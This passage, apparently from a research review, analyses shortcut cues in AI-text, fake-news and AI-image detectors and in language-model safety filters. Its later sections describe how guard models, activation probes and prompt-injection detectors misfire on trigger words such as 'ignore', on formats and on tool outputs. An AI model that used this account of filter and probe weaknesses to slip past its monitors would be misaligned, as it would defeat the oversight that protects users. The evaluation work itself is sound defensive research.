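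A detector with a low false positive rate can still miss many AI-written texts. Pangram 4 missed 29% of the AI-written texts in a test with languages other than English. Plagramme missed 4% of Czech texts by GPT-4o but 35% of those by Llama. Expert readers similarly do worse on text from a language model they have never used.

The fault that Liang and colleagues described is therefore most likely in detectors that apply a single threshold to raw perplexity, because writing by people with a limited vocabulary will often fall below it. Among comparison methods, Binoculars and DetectLLM-LRR almost never flagged the human-written documents in the editing study, while Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flagged about a fifth to a quarter of them. Open classifiers such as RADAR and Desklib can have high false positive rates for reasons that have little to do with perplexity. Recent versions of GPTZero and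 Pangram did not show the fault in admissions essays at strict settings, but Plagramme still flagged nearly a quarter of the TOEFL essays. GPTZero was one of the seven detectors in the 2023 study, so a result for one version of a product may not hold for the next.

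## What do detectors of fake news and AI-made images respond to?

Datasets of fake news and AI-made images are often flawed because their two classes come from different sources. True and false articles come from different publishers, as in the ISOT corpus, while real photographs come from online collections and generated pictures come from a model. In ISOT, traces of the source seem to explain almost all of a classifier's score. Image detectors are harder to judge because image generators leave real traces of their own.

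### The ISOT corpus

The ISOT corpus combines 21,417 Reuters articles with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Classifiers trained on it routinely exceed 98% accuracy. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word or pair of words, and removed possible cues one at a time to see what that accuracy depended on.

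Most of the results are F1 scores, the measure that *HateXplain* used for highlighted words. Here F1 combines precision, P, the share of articles labelled fake that really are from the fake class, with recall, R, the share of fake articles that the classifier catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The corpus lists a subject for each article. Every Reuters article has the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and every fake article has one of six other subjects. A classifier given only the subject reached an F1 of 1.000.

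The text also reveals the source, because Reuters articles usually open with a city and the agency's name in brackets. The name appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so labeling every article without it as fake would give an F1 of about 0.996. The corpus also contains 6,251 duplicates. If they are not removed, 19.4% of the test articles appear word for word in the training set, and a classifier can label these correctly by memorizing them.

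| What the classifier learned from | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.000 |
| Headline and text, as published | 0.9935 |
| The same, without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| The same, without the agency's name | 0.9886 |
| Without duplicates or the agency's name | 0.9814 |
| Also without the 1,000 most influential words | 0.9263 |
| Headlines only, without duplicates or the agency's name | 0.9265 |

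After all three leaks (the subject field, the agency's name and the duplicates) were removed, the F1 was still 0.9814, far too high for a program that cannot check facts. The remaining cues were spread across the whole text. "Said" and the names of weekdays pointed to Reuters, while "video", "featured image" and "getty images" pointed to the other outlets. Without the leaks, 543 training articles were enough for an F1 of 0.933. Verma concludes that nobody can clean this corpus by filtering out words, because the shortcut is a whole way of writing and laying out articles.

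### Worse ranking or a badly placed threshold?

Verma then trained the classifiers on Reuters articles about American politics and fake articles on three subjects, and tested them on Reuters world news and fake articles on the other three subjects. The best linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.9905 on a random split to 0.8067 on these new topics.

Such a drop can happen because the classifier has become worse at ranking fake articles above real ones, or because it still ranks them well but its threshold is now in the wrong place. F1 also depends on how common fake articles are, and their share fell from 46% in the random test set to 12% in the new one. When a larger share of articles are real, the same false positive rate produces more false alarms for every fake article caught.

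To separate these causes, Verma calculated several scores for each test. One is the F1 at the best possible threshold, which can be found only by using the test labels. Another keeps the original threshold but randomly discards real articles until the fake share is back at 46%. Average precision needs no threshold. To calculate it, articles are ranked from highest to lowest score, and the precision at each fake article is averaged. The table also covers DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which Verma fine-tuned on the same articles.

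| Score | Linear, random split | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 at the original threshold | 0.991 | 0.807 | 0.999 | 0.259 |
| F1 at the best threshold | 0.992 | 0.889 | 1.000 | 0.802 |
| F1 with the original share of fakes | 0.991 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.689 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
| AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |

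For the linear classifier, restoring the share of fakes recovers about 14 of the 18 lost points. The rest of the loss comes mainly from the false positive rate, which rose from 0.6% to about 5.5% by these figures. DistilBERT was almost perfect on the random split but labelled about 77% of the Reuters world news articles fake. A better threshold would correct many of these errors, but choosing one requires labelled articles on the new topics. DistilBERT's score on the validation set, the articles held back from training to choose the best version, was 0.9995, so it did not reveal the problem.

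Average precision depends partly on the share of fakes among the articles tested. A random ranking has an average precision equal to that share, and when fakes are rare, each badly ranked real article lowers the score more. Verma is therefore not quite right to present the falls in average precision, 5.2 points for the linear classifier and 12.9 for DistilBERT, as pure losses of ranking ability. The AUC, which does not depend on the mix of articles, fell by only 1.2 and 3.5 points. Both measures show that the ranking became worse, and that DistilBERT lost more. Rarity alone cannot explain the loss, because when Verma tested the linear classifier on the newest articles, of which only 11% were fake, its average precision was 0.996.

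DistilBERT's larger loss suggests that a more capable model may not avoid a shortcut. DistilBERT did worse than the linear classifier with all five random seeds, but it is only one small model trained with one recipe.

All the real articles in the new-topic test still came from Reuters, so the classifiers could still rely on its house style. To remove that advantage, Verma ran them on LIAR, a benchmark of short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance, and all of them were less accurate than calling every statement true. They had evidently learned little or nothing about falsehood that carried over to LIAR. The texts were also much shorter, about 18 words instead of 415, so the change in length could also have contributed to the failure.

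### When true and false text share an author

People may write differently when they lie, so detecting deception by style makes some sense for human authors. Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* that this difference disappears when a language model writes the text, because the model's style stays much the same whatever its user intends. They built two benchmarks in which honest and deceptive users both used a model, to complete articles in one and to edit them in the other. Style could reveal that a model had produced the text but was a poor guide to whether the text was true.

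Suppose a reporter and a propagandist ask the same model to finish an article, and the reporter supplies correct figures while the propagandist supplies invented ones. A detector that relies on the model's style will flag both articles or neither. AI authorship would be an excellent cue for falsehood if people used language models only to deceive, but it becomes a weaker cue as more people use them honestly. The language models in the experiment are old, but newer ones do not obviously weaken this argument. The argument applies only to detectors that rely on style, so a system that looks up the figures could still tell the articles apart.

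### Sentiment, style and topic

ISOT is an extreme case, since many other datasets label individual claims. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in 14 existing misinformation datasets and two new ones. They built the new datasets from question-and-answer collections, turning each answer into a statement and making some of the statements false. The false statements resemble "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki", which has nothing wrong in its tone or wording.

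For each dataset, the team sorted items by sentiment, style (subjective or neutral), topic and perplexity. They then chose training items in which one of these cues correlated with the label, and test items in which the correlation was reversed. For instance, if most false training items were negative in tone, most false test items were positive. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on a random selection of the same size. The table gives unweighted average results for a classifier based on DeBERTa, a language model related to BERT. The sentiment row omits one dataset that allowed no comparison.

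| Cue | Accuracy after random selection | Accuracy after training on the reversed cue |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 81% | 57% |
| Style | 82% | 73% |
| Topic | 82% | 73% |
| Perplexity | 81% | 54% |

The averages combine very different results. On Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, reversing the sentiment cue lowered accuracy from 90% to 31%. On several other datasets it made little or no difference, and reversing the style cue sometimes raised accuracy. Many of the percentages are consistent with test sets of only a few dozen items, so the individual results are unreliable. The experiment also created the correlations between cues and labels by selecting items. In Pheme as collected, true and false items had similar distributions of all four cues. The 31% therefore measures how readily a classifier picks up a sentiment shortcut, and is little evidence of whether classifiers trained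 on the original data rely on one.

In a second experiment, the team planted stronger cues. They had the language model Llama 3 rewrite both true and false items, for example with simple words for one class and complex words for the other, and again reversed the pairing in the test. DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 6.4%, far below chance, because the classifier relied on word choice, which now indicated the wrong class. When Llama 3 instead imitated writers of different ages or genders, accuracy fell only to about 74%, but human experts could hardly recognise these imitations, so the rewriting had probably failed.

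The planted words had little effect on two language models that the team asked to judge each item. Mistral's accuracy went from 53.9% to 54.3% and Llama 3's from 58.8% to 56.9%. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because the models had not trained on the doctored items and so could not have learned the false link between those words and the labels. Their accuracy was also not much better than guessing to begin with.

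The proposed remedy, SMF, uses a language model to paraphrase the items, summarise their facts and neutralise their sentiment, so that the classifier sees the same content in different forms. Wan and colleagues combined it with five classifiers and report that it consistently made them more robust to the planted cues across the 16 datasets. Rewriting is well suited to removing these cues because rewriting introduced them, but it cannot supply the evidence needed to judge whether a claim is true.

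### JPEG photographs and PNG fakes

Most photographs online are JPEG files. JPEG saves space by dividing a picture into small blocks and rounding off fine detail, which leaves faint patterns in the pixels. Image generators usually save their output as PNG, which keeps every pixel unchanged. A detector trained on downloaded photographs and generated pictures can therefore learn to separate them by JPEG patterns instead of by signs of how they were made. Saving all the files in one format is not enough to remove this cue, since a JPEG converted to PNG keeps its patterns.

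Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found this difference in six common datasets. They studied detectors trained on GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs with pictures from eight generators. The detectors missed more generated pictures as the team compressed them further, even at high quality settings. But compression might have destroyed the traces that generators leave.

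The team therefore tested real photographs of faces that had never been compressed. These contain no generator traces to destroy, so any change in the result after compression must come from the compression. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney had learned to associate JPEG patterns with real photographs. It wrongly flagged about 20% of the uncompressed photographs, 5% at a JPEG quality of 95, which few people could tell from the original, and none at a quality of 60.

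Detectors also responded to image size. Each generator produces pictures of a fixed size, while the photographs vary. Detectors usually shrink every picture to the same dimensions first, which leaves traces that depend on the amount of shrinking. After removing the difference in compression, Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated pictures used in training. When the team matched the photographs and generated pictures in both compression and size, accuracy on pictures from unfamiliar generators rose by more than 11 percentage points for two kinds of network. Evidently, the detectors could learn real traces of generation once the easier cues were gone.

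Developers still run into this problem. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested five detector scores on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 faces made by the generator StyleGAN. The best one had an AUC of 0.996. After a reviewer asked about compression, they examined 250 files from each class. In this sample, all the photographs had one set of JPEG rounding values in their headers and all the generated faces had another, so a program could separate the classes from the headers alone. On a second dataset of 80 screenshots, the same detector's AUC was 0.456, which is consistent with chance. Taking a screenshot erases earlier compression differences, but the second dataset also had different subjects and generators, so the team cannot say which change lowered the AUC or how much of the 0.996 came from compression.

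### Bias and lack of robustness

A detector that does worse on compressed pictures may have learned the wrong cue, or compression may have removed the right one. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, try to tell these apart by looking at the direction in which scores move. The team alters a picture and records the change in its score, which runs from 0 (real) to 1 (AI-made). If s_R is the average change for real pictures and s_F the average change for generated ones, their measure of sensitivity is

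ATS = average over all strengths of |s_R + s_F|.

The reasoning is that if compression only hides the evidence, average scores should rise towards 0.5 for real pictures and fall towards it by about as much for generated ones, so the two changes cancel. If the detector treats compression as a sign of one class, both averages move in the same direction and the changes add up. The measure can range from 0 to 2.

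They first tried this on detectors whose training they controlled. One trained on all kinds of pictures at random compression levels had an ATS of 0.053. Another, trained on compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes, had an ATS of 1.059. When only the fakes in the training data were compressed, the ATS was 0.876 and the scores moved towards "AI-made" instead. They then compressed pictures to test six published detectors. The table shows the results for photographs that had never been compressed and matching generated pictures.

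| Detector | Average change, real pictures | Average change, generated pictures | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | +0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | +0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | +0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | +0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | +0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

AIDE's average accuracy and AUC improved under compression, so those figures alone would have hidden the problem. One possible reason for the problem is that AIDE was trained on ImageNet photographs and pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion, the combination that gives GenImage its format cue. Ricker and colleagues suggest that AIDE may also rely on fine detail that JPEG alters. Another version of AIDE was the best detector in the study by Singh and colleagues. The photographs in that study were more heavily compressed than the AI-made images, so a similar bias would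 have raised its score.

The smaller ATS values are harder to interpret. A detector may call a picture real whenever it finds no trace of generation. If compression erased those traces, it would lower the scores of generated pictures but not of real ones, giving a positive ATS even if the detector had not learned to associate JPEG with "real". AIDE's result is not ambiguous in this way, because its scores for real photographs also fell. Most of the other five detectors were only moderately sensitive to JPEG, though all six responded to rotation.

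### What remains after the formats match?

Some detectors need no training on labelled pictures, so they cannot learn a format cue from a dataset, but a dataset's formats can still distort their results. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested two such methods on 800 photographs and 700 generated pictures from GenImage. One method compresses a picture and rebuilds it with a network called an autoencoder, and treats a closer match to the original as a sign that the picture was generated. The other adds faint noise and measures how much a second network's description of the picture changes, on the assumption that the description changes less for real pictures.

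With the original files, heavy compression appeared to help one version of the first method, raising its AUC from 0.740 to 0.762. When the team resaved all the images as JPEG at quality 95 before the test, the rise shrank to 0.011 and came almost entirely from one generator, BigGAN. Resaving changed the AUC on images without further compression by at most 0.010 for any method. For these methods, the format difference had distorted claims about robustness much more than the basic scores.

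Compressing both the photographs and the generated pictures as JPEGs was an incomplete correction, because the photographs had then been compressed twice and the generated pictures only once. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) more carefully compresses only the generated pictures, at about the same quality as the real ones, and calls the resulting version of GenImage unbiased.

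Results still differed widely between generators after Zhou and Wang matched the formats. The noise method had an AUC of 0.901 for BigGAN but 0.400 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is worse than guessing, because the Stable Diffusion pictures changed less than real photographs did. With weaker noise, the method did slightly better than chance on them. The researchers themselves assumed that real pictures change less, and this assumption failed for some generators, just as low perplexity fails as a sign of AI-written text.

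Trained detectors may still rely on other shortcuts. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, suspect this because their detector's training error dropped sharply within about 100 steps. Real generator traces could be just as easy to learn, so the speed alone is weak evidence of a shortcut.

### Pasting the original pixels back

The clearest evidence of a cue other than file format comes from inpainting, in which a model replaces part of a photograph. Many inpainting tools run the whole photograph through an autoencoder, even if the user wants to change only a small part. The rebuilt background looks the same but loses some very fine detail. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) pasted the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited area of inpainted pictures, leaving the generated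 part unchanged. They made 30,000 sets, each with an original, an inpainted and a pasted-back picture, and saved all the pictures through the same JPEG process.

| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary inpainting | Accuracy, original background restored |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% |

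The detectors had mostly been responding to the background. B-Free did best, but in about three quarters of cases the edit covered a fifth of the picture or less, and there its accuracy was only 56%. To rule out other explanations, such as a visible seam around the edit, the team tested Corvi2023 on pictures with different combinations of real and generated parts.

| Picture | Share labelled AI-made |
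|---|---|
| Real photograph | 1% |
| Real photograph passed through the autoencoder | 91% |
| Inpainted picture with the real content pasted back into the edited area | 88% |
| Ordinary inpainted picture | 89% |
| Inpainted picture with the original background restored | 11% |

A photograph with no generated content was flagged slightly more often than an actual edit. Whether the autoencoder's trace counts as a shortcut depends on what the detector is used for. The trace is real evidence of AI in a picture generated entirely by a model, but in an edited photograph it is a by-product that disappears when the software keeps the original background. Nebioglu and colleagues point out that several common tools, including Photoshop's Generative Fill, already keep the original background or offer that as an option.

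The detectors could still respond to generated content. Given only the edited area, Corvi2023 was about 75% accurate, both for ordinary inpainted pictures and for those with the original background. The typical edit covered about 4% of the picture, so a detector that gives one score to the whole picture may miss this evidence among the real pixels. People also had trouble. In a study, 153 participants recognised 63.8% of ordinary inpainted pictures and 56.2% of those with the original background.

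Retraining helped only partly. A detector trained on an equal mix of both kinds of edit kept 88.8% accuracy on ordinary inpainting. The best mixture reached 69.4% on pictures with restored backgrounds, and 58.6% when the edits came from an inpainting tool absent from its training data.

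## What do the safety filters of language models respond to?

A safety filter is a classifier meant to flag harmful requests to a language model, or harmful answers from it, so that whoever runs the model can block them. Filters respond to harmful content, but some also respond to alarming words in harmless sentences, the format of the text, and whether a request is a question or a command. Some filters flag almost all harmless text that looks suspicious, while others flag almost none.

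Many filters are guard models, a type that researchers have also tested on user posts. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) distinguish judging a request from judging an answer in light of the request. Harmful answers tend to follow harmful requests, so a filter can use the request as a shortcut for judging the answer. To test for this, the team paired each of 250 harmless answers once with a harmless request and once with a harmful one, and asked the filters to judge only the answer. The harmful request raised the share of answers flagged by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. The share hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for requests and answers. Some of the other filters may therefore have been judging the whole exchange because their instructions did not separate the tasks clearly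 enough.

### Questions and commands

The developers of the WildGuard filter used a language model to write many of its training examples. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) noticed that the harmless examples tend to be questions, such as "How do I crush the competition and come out on top?" The harmful ones tend to be commands, such as an instruction to write a blog post shaming a teenager.

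To find the words that best separate the two classes, the team ranked them by local mutual information. For a word w and a label y, this is

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y | w) / p(y)),

where p(w, y) is how often the word and the label occur together, p(y | w) is how common the label is when the word is present, and p(y) is how common it is overall. Suppose that half of 1,000 training prompts are harmful. "Write" appears in 100 prompts, 90 of them harmful, so its score for the harmful label is 0.09 · log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.053. "Grenade" appears in five prompts, all harmful, and scores only 0.0035. The measure favors common words, even if rarer ones are more reliable.

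In WildGuard's training data, the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can" had the highest scores for the harmless label. Words associated with the harmful label included "write", "generate" and "create", but also "the" and "of".

These scores describe the data and don't show whether the filters use the words. To test this, the team made meaningless prompts, such as "controversial target from against", by stringing together 1 to 100 words drawn from the 100 most strongly associated with harm. WildGuard and NemoGuard generally rejected more of these prompts as the number of words grew, which did not happen with random words. This reliance on words also lets some harmful requests through.

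Rejecting a meaningless list is a mistake, but few users would ever encounter it. Words like "controversial" and "target" also suggest a topic, so a filter that responds to them may be responding to the topic rather than to the difference between questions and commands.

Tasawong and colleagues then ran WildGuard on six sets of test prompts. They compared its precision with the words in the harmless prompts.

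| Data | Words associated with "harmless" | Words associated with "harmful" | WildGuard's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33% | 17% | – |
| XSTest | 29% | 13% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 18% | 28% | 92.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 4% | 31% | 68.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7% | 26% | 58.2% |
| ToxicChat | 11% | 24% | 57.4% |
| ORBench | 15% | 30% | 39.9% |

Precision was highest on XSTest, where the harmless prompts use much the same words as those in the training data. But word choice explains only part of the pattern, because precision was 92.6% on WildGuardTest and 39.9% on ORBench, even though their harmless prompts have a similar mix of words. ORBench tests for excessive refusals, and the team used only its hard harmless prompts. Precision also depends on the share of harmful prompts in a set.

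XSTest gives another reason to doubt that WildGuard mainly distinguishes questions from commands. WildGuard flagged 91.5% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, although they contain even more of the words associated with "harmless" (36%) and few of those associated with "harmful" (14%).

### Subtracting the effect of the words

The team also tried to correct the filter's scores without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and ran the filter on the result. They then subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original one:

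corrected score = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X).

Here f(X) is the filter's score for prompt X, λ is a weight that depends on the share of associated words in the prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. Applying the correction to the words associated with harm, with α at 0.8, raised average precision over the six sets from 69.2% to 73.9% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 89.1%.

If these averages described a single test with 1,000 harmful prompts, the correction would reduce false alarms from about 417 to 315, but the filter would miss 45 more harmful prompts. This is expected because the correction removes useful evidence along with the shortcut. A shuffled request for a weapon, for example, still contains the weapon's name. Raising the threshold would also raise precision and lower recall. The result therefore shows that words influence the score, but not that correcting for them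 works better than flagging fewer prompts.

### Probes on a model's activations

Some filters use a language model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a text. One such filter is a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Training a probe doesn't change the language model. Running one takes little extra computation when the model is already processing the request, and the probe might be able to detect harmfulness if the model represents it internally.

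In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of datasets, one harmful and one harmless. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate too.

The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts but keep their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", for example. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased them to no longer follow the pattern of the harmful prompts, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include questions like "How to kill a Python process".

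Each class in the training data came from a single source, as in the ISOT corpus of fake news, so the probes could tell the classes apart by source without learning anything about harm. The experiment shows what a probe learns from such data, but the language model's activations may still contain a better cue.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on a much broader collection of about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. About 47% of the prompts were malicious, and these included harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in something the model reads, such as an email, to make it do what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked.

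Fomin first tested a probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which divides the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The AUC was 0.996. Fomin then left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. The AUC over all these tests was 0.912, so a random malicious prompt scored below a random harmless one about 9% of the time, compared with 0.4% in cross-validation. For three other language models, the gap between the two AUCs was between 8 and 16.5 points.

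Many of the datasets contain only harmless or only malicious prompts. Every email in the collection from the energy company Enron is harmless, so recognizing an Enron email is enough to label it correctly. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails when its training data included others from the collection, and 17.4% when it did not. For five datasets that mix harmless and malicious prompts, accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points when the dataset was missing from training, so single-class datasets explain only part of the gap.

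The gap also has causes other than shortcuts. A held-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that appears in no other dataset, and a classifier that doesn't rely on shortcuts could still perform poorly on it. The overall AUC combines scores from a different probe for each held-out dataset. If one probe's scores run higher than another's, the AUC can fall even if each probe ranks its own prompts well.

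### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find out which cues depended on particular datasets. This kind of network learns to rebuild a model's activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For Llama 3.1, it turned each token's 4,096 activations into 131,072 features, about 47 of which were active. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept, which is rarely true of individual activations.

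Fomin trained a classifier on these features and gave each feature a retention score. If the weight of feature j is w_j when the classifier learns from all the datasets and w_j^(−i) when dataset i is missing, the score is

r_j = minimum over all i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 with all three datasets in a collection, 0.7 without the first, 0.8 without the second and 0.1 without the third. The ratios of the last three weights to the full-collection weight are 0.875, 1 and 0.125, so the retention score is 0.125, and most of the feature's weight depends on the third dataset.

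Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its score was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts in Llama 3.1 and 44% in Gemma 3, a larger model from Google. Other reasonable cutoffs gave shares from 14% to 56%. A useful feature can also have a low score. For example, if only one dataset contained instructions hidden in a web page, a feature that correctly detected such instructions would lose its weight when that dataset was missing.

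Removing the 14 shortcut features found in Llama 3.1 changed the AUC on missing datasets by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts caused the gap.

Standard remedies did not close it either. The table shows how each changed overall accuracy on the missing datasets.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy (points) |
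|---|---|
| Training the classifier to hide the dataset's identity from a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Balancing the types of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Setting the shortcut features to zero (Gemma 3 only) | +0.7 |

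Removing the directions that identify the dataset raised accuracy on one collection of prompt injections by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry some information about whether a prompt is malicious. Fomin tried only a limited range of settings, so one of these methods might do better with more careful tuning.

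### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Words such as "ignore" are common both in ordinary requests and in prompt injections, which often tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test called NotInject to measure how often detectors mistake harmless prompts for injections. They compared word frequencies in injections and harmless prompts, and had a language model and three people with security expertise narrow the results to 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and the researchers checked them by hand.

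The table compares false alarms on NotInject with those on ordinary harmless prompts.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 73% | 99% | 97% |
| Deepset | 66% | 95% | 92% |
| Fmops | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 14% | 43% | 49% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 9% | 13% | 79% |
| LakeraGuard (commercial) | 9% | 12% | 53% |
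| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 0.3% | 28% |

ProtectAI v2's false alarm rate tripled when prompts contained trigger words, which is clearer evidence that detectors rely on those words than the higher rates of PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops. Those three flagged most ordinary prompts too, so they would have had high rates on almost any harmless text. Every prompt in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. This makes it misleading for Li and Liu to describe ProtectAI v2's 57% accuracy on the test as close to random guessing.

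Li and Liu also trained their own detector, InjecGuard, to raise fewer false alarms. They ran an early version on each token in its vocabulary by itself, then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the tokens it flagged. Retraining with these sentences reduced the false alarm rate on NotInject from 36% to 13%. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the NotInject prompts, so part of the improvement may come from the shared style.

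More recent filters do much better on NotInject. Seven of the eight that Lek and colleagues tested flagged no more than 3.5% of the prompts, regardless of how many trigger words the prompts contained. The eighth, IBM's Granite Guardian, flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. But most of these filters detect harmful content in general, so they may never have learned to treat "ignore" as suspicious.

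PHTest is a harder test for such filters because its harmless prompts contain words that suggest violence or crime, as in "how to kill a mosquito". A small version of Granite Guardian flagged 72% of them, WildGuard 23%, the largest Qwen3Guard 20% and Llama Guard 3 5%. The largest ShieldGemma flagged 2%, but it also missed much of the harmful text in other tests. Lek and colleagues' own filter, LLaDA-Guard, flagged 12%.

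### Harmless tool outputs

Language models increasingly work as agents that use tools to read email, search databases or make payments. A detector can check each tool's output for injections before the agent sees it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on outputs that were certain to be harmless. The outputs came from two existing benchmarks that simulate an agent's work, AgentDojo (office, banking and travel tasks) and τ-bench (customer service for a shop and an airline). Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without an attacker or a language model, which produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench.

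PIGuard, formerly called InjecGuard, gave the highest possible injection score to one of the outputs, which read only "Password updated." The table shows some of the results, along with false alarms on ordinary text from emails, web pages and software documentation.

| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks affected | τ-bench outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
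| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

A task counts as affected if the detector flags any of its outputs, because a flag could stop the agent from finishing. AgentDojo tasks average 3.5 outputs. If a detector has a 30% chance of flagging each output, independently of the others, about 71% of tasks with that many outputs will contain a false alarm, which is close to the actual figure for ProtectAI v2.

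A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary text did not predict these results well, but detectors with high rates on one agent benchmark tended to have high rates on the other. PIGuard's training against trigger words evidently did not prevent false alarms on tool outputs. Liu argues that detectors work best on text in the same form as their training data, and Horizon-Labs was trained on agents' tool outputs. However, Prompt Guard 2 had almost no false alarms, even though its documentation does not mention such training.

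The same problem affects comparisons of how many attacks detectors catch. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, similarly found that the best detector depended on the test setting, and that a simple word-based classifier remained competitive on a benchmark where harmless prompts closely resemble attacks.

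A general language model can also serve as the detector, but its false alarm rate depends heavily on its instructions. In a test by Fomin, Llama 3.1 flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts when asked to judge them. When told to act as a security analyst, it flagged 18.9%, including 91% of the harmless emails taken from BIPIA.

Liu's clearest evidence that format is a cue comes from changing the format but not the content. AgentDojo labels each piece of information in an output, like the field names on a form. Removing these labels reduced PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of attacks it caught stayed at about 74%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a tag stating where a text came from. Changing the tag from "other" to "tool result" reduced Sheltron's false positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%.

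## How do shortcuts become unequal errors across groups and topics?

A classifier that relies on a cue as a shortcut makes more mistakes on posts that contain that cue. If one group uses the cue more often in harmless posts, the classifier will wrongly flag more of that group's posts, even if it has no information about the authors.

### One cue, two false positive rates

Suppose a classifier flags 40% of harmless posts that contain a certain cue and 2% of those without it. One group uses the cue in 30% of its harmless posts, and another uses it in 5%. The first group's false positive rate is 0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 2% = 13.4%. The second group's is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%.

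More generally, let p be the false positive rate for posts with the cue and q the rate for posts without it. If a group uses the cue in a share c of its harmless posts, its false positive rate is q + c(p − q). The gap between two groups is then

(c₁ − c₂)(p − q),

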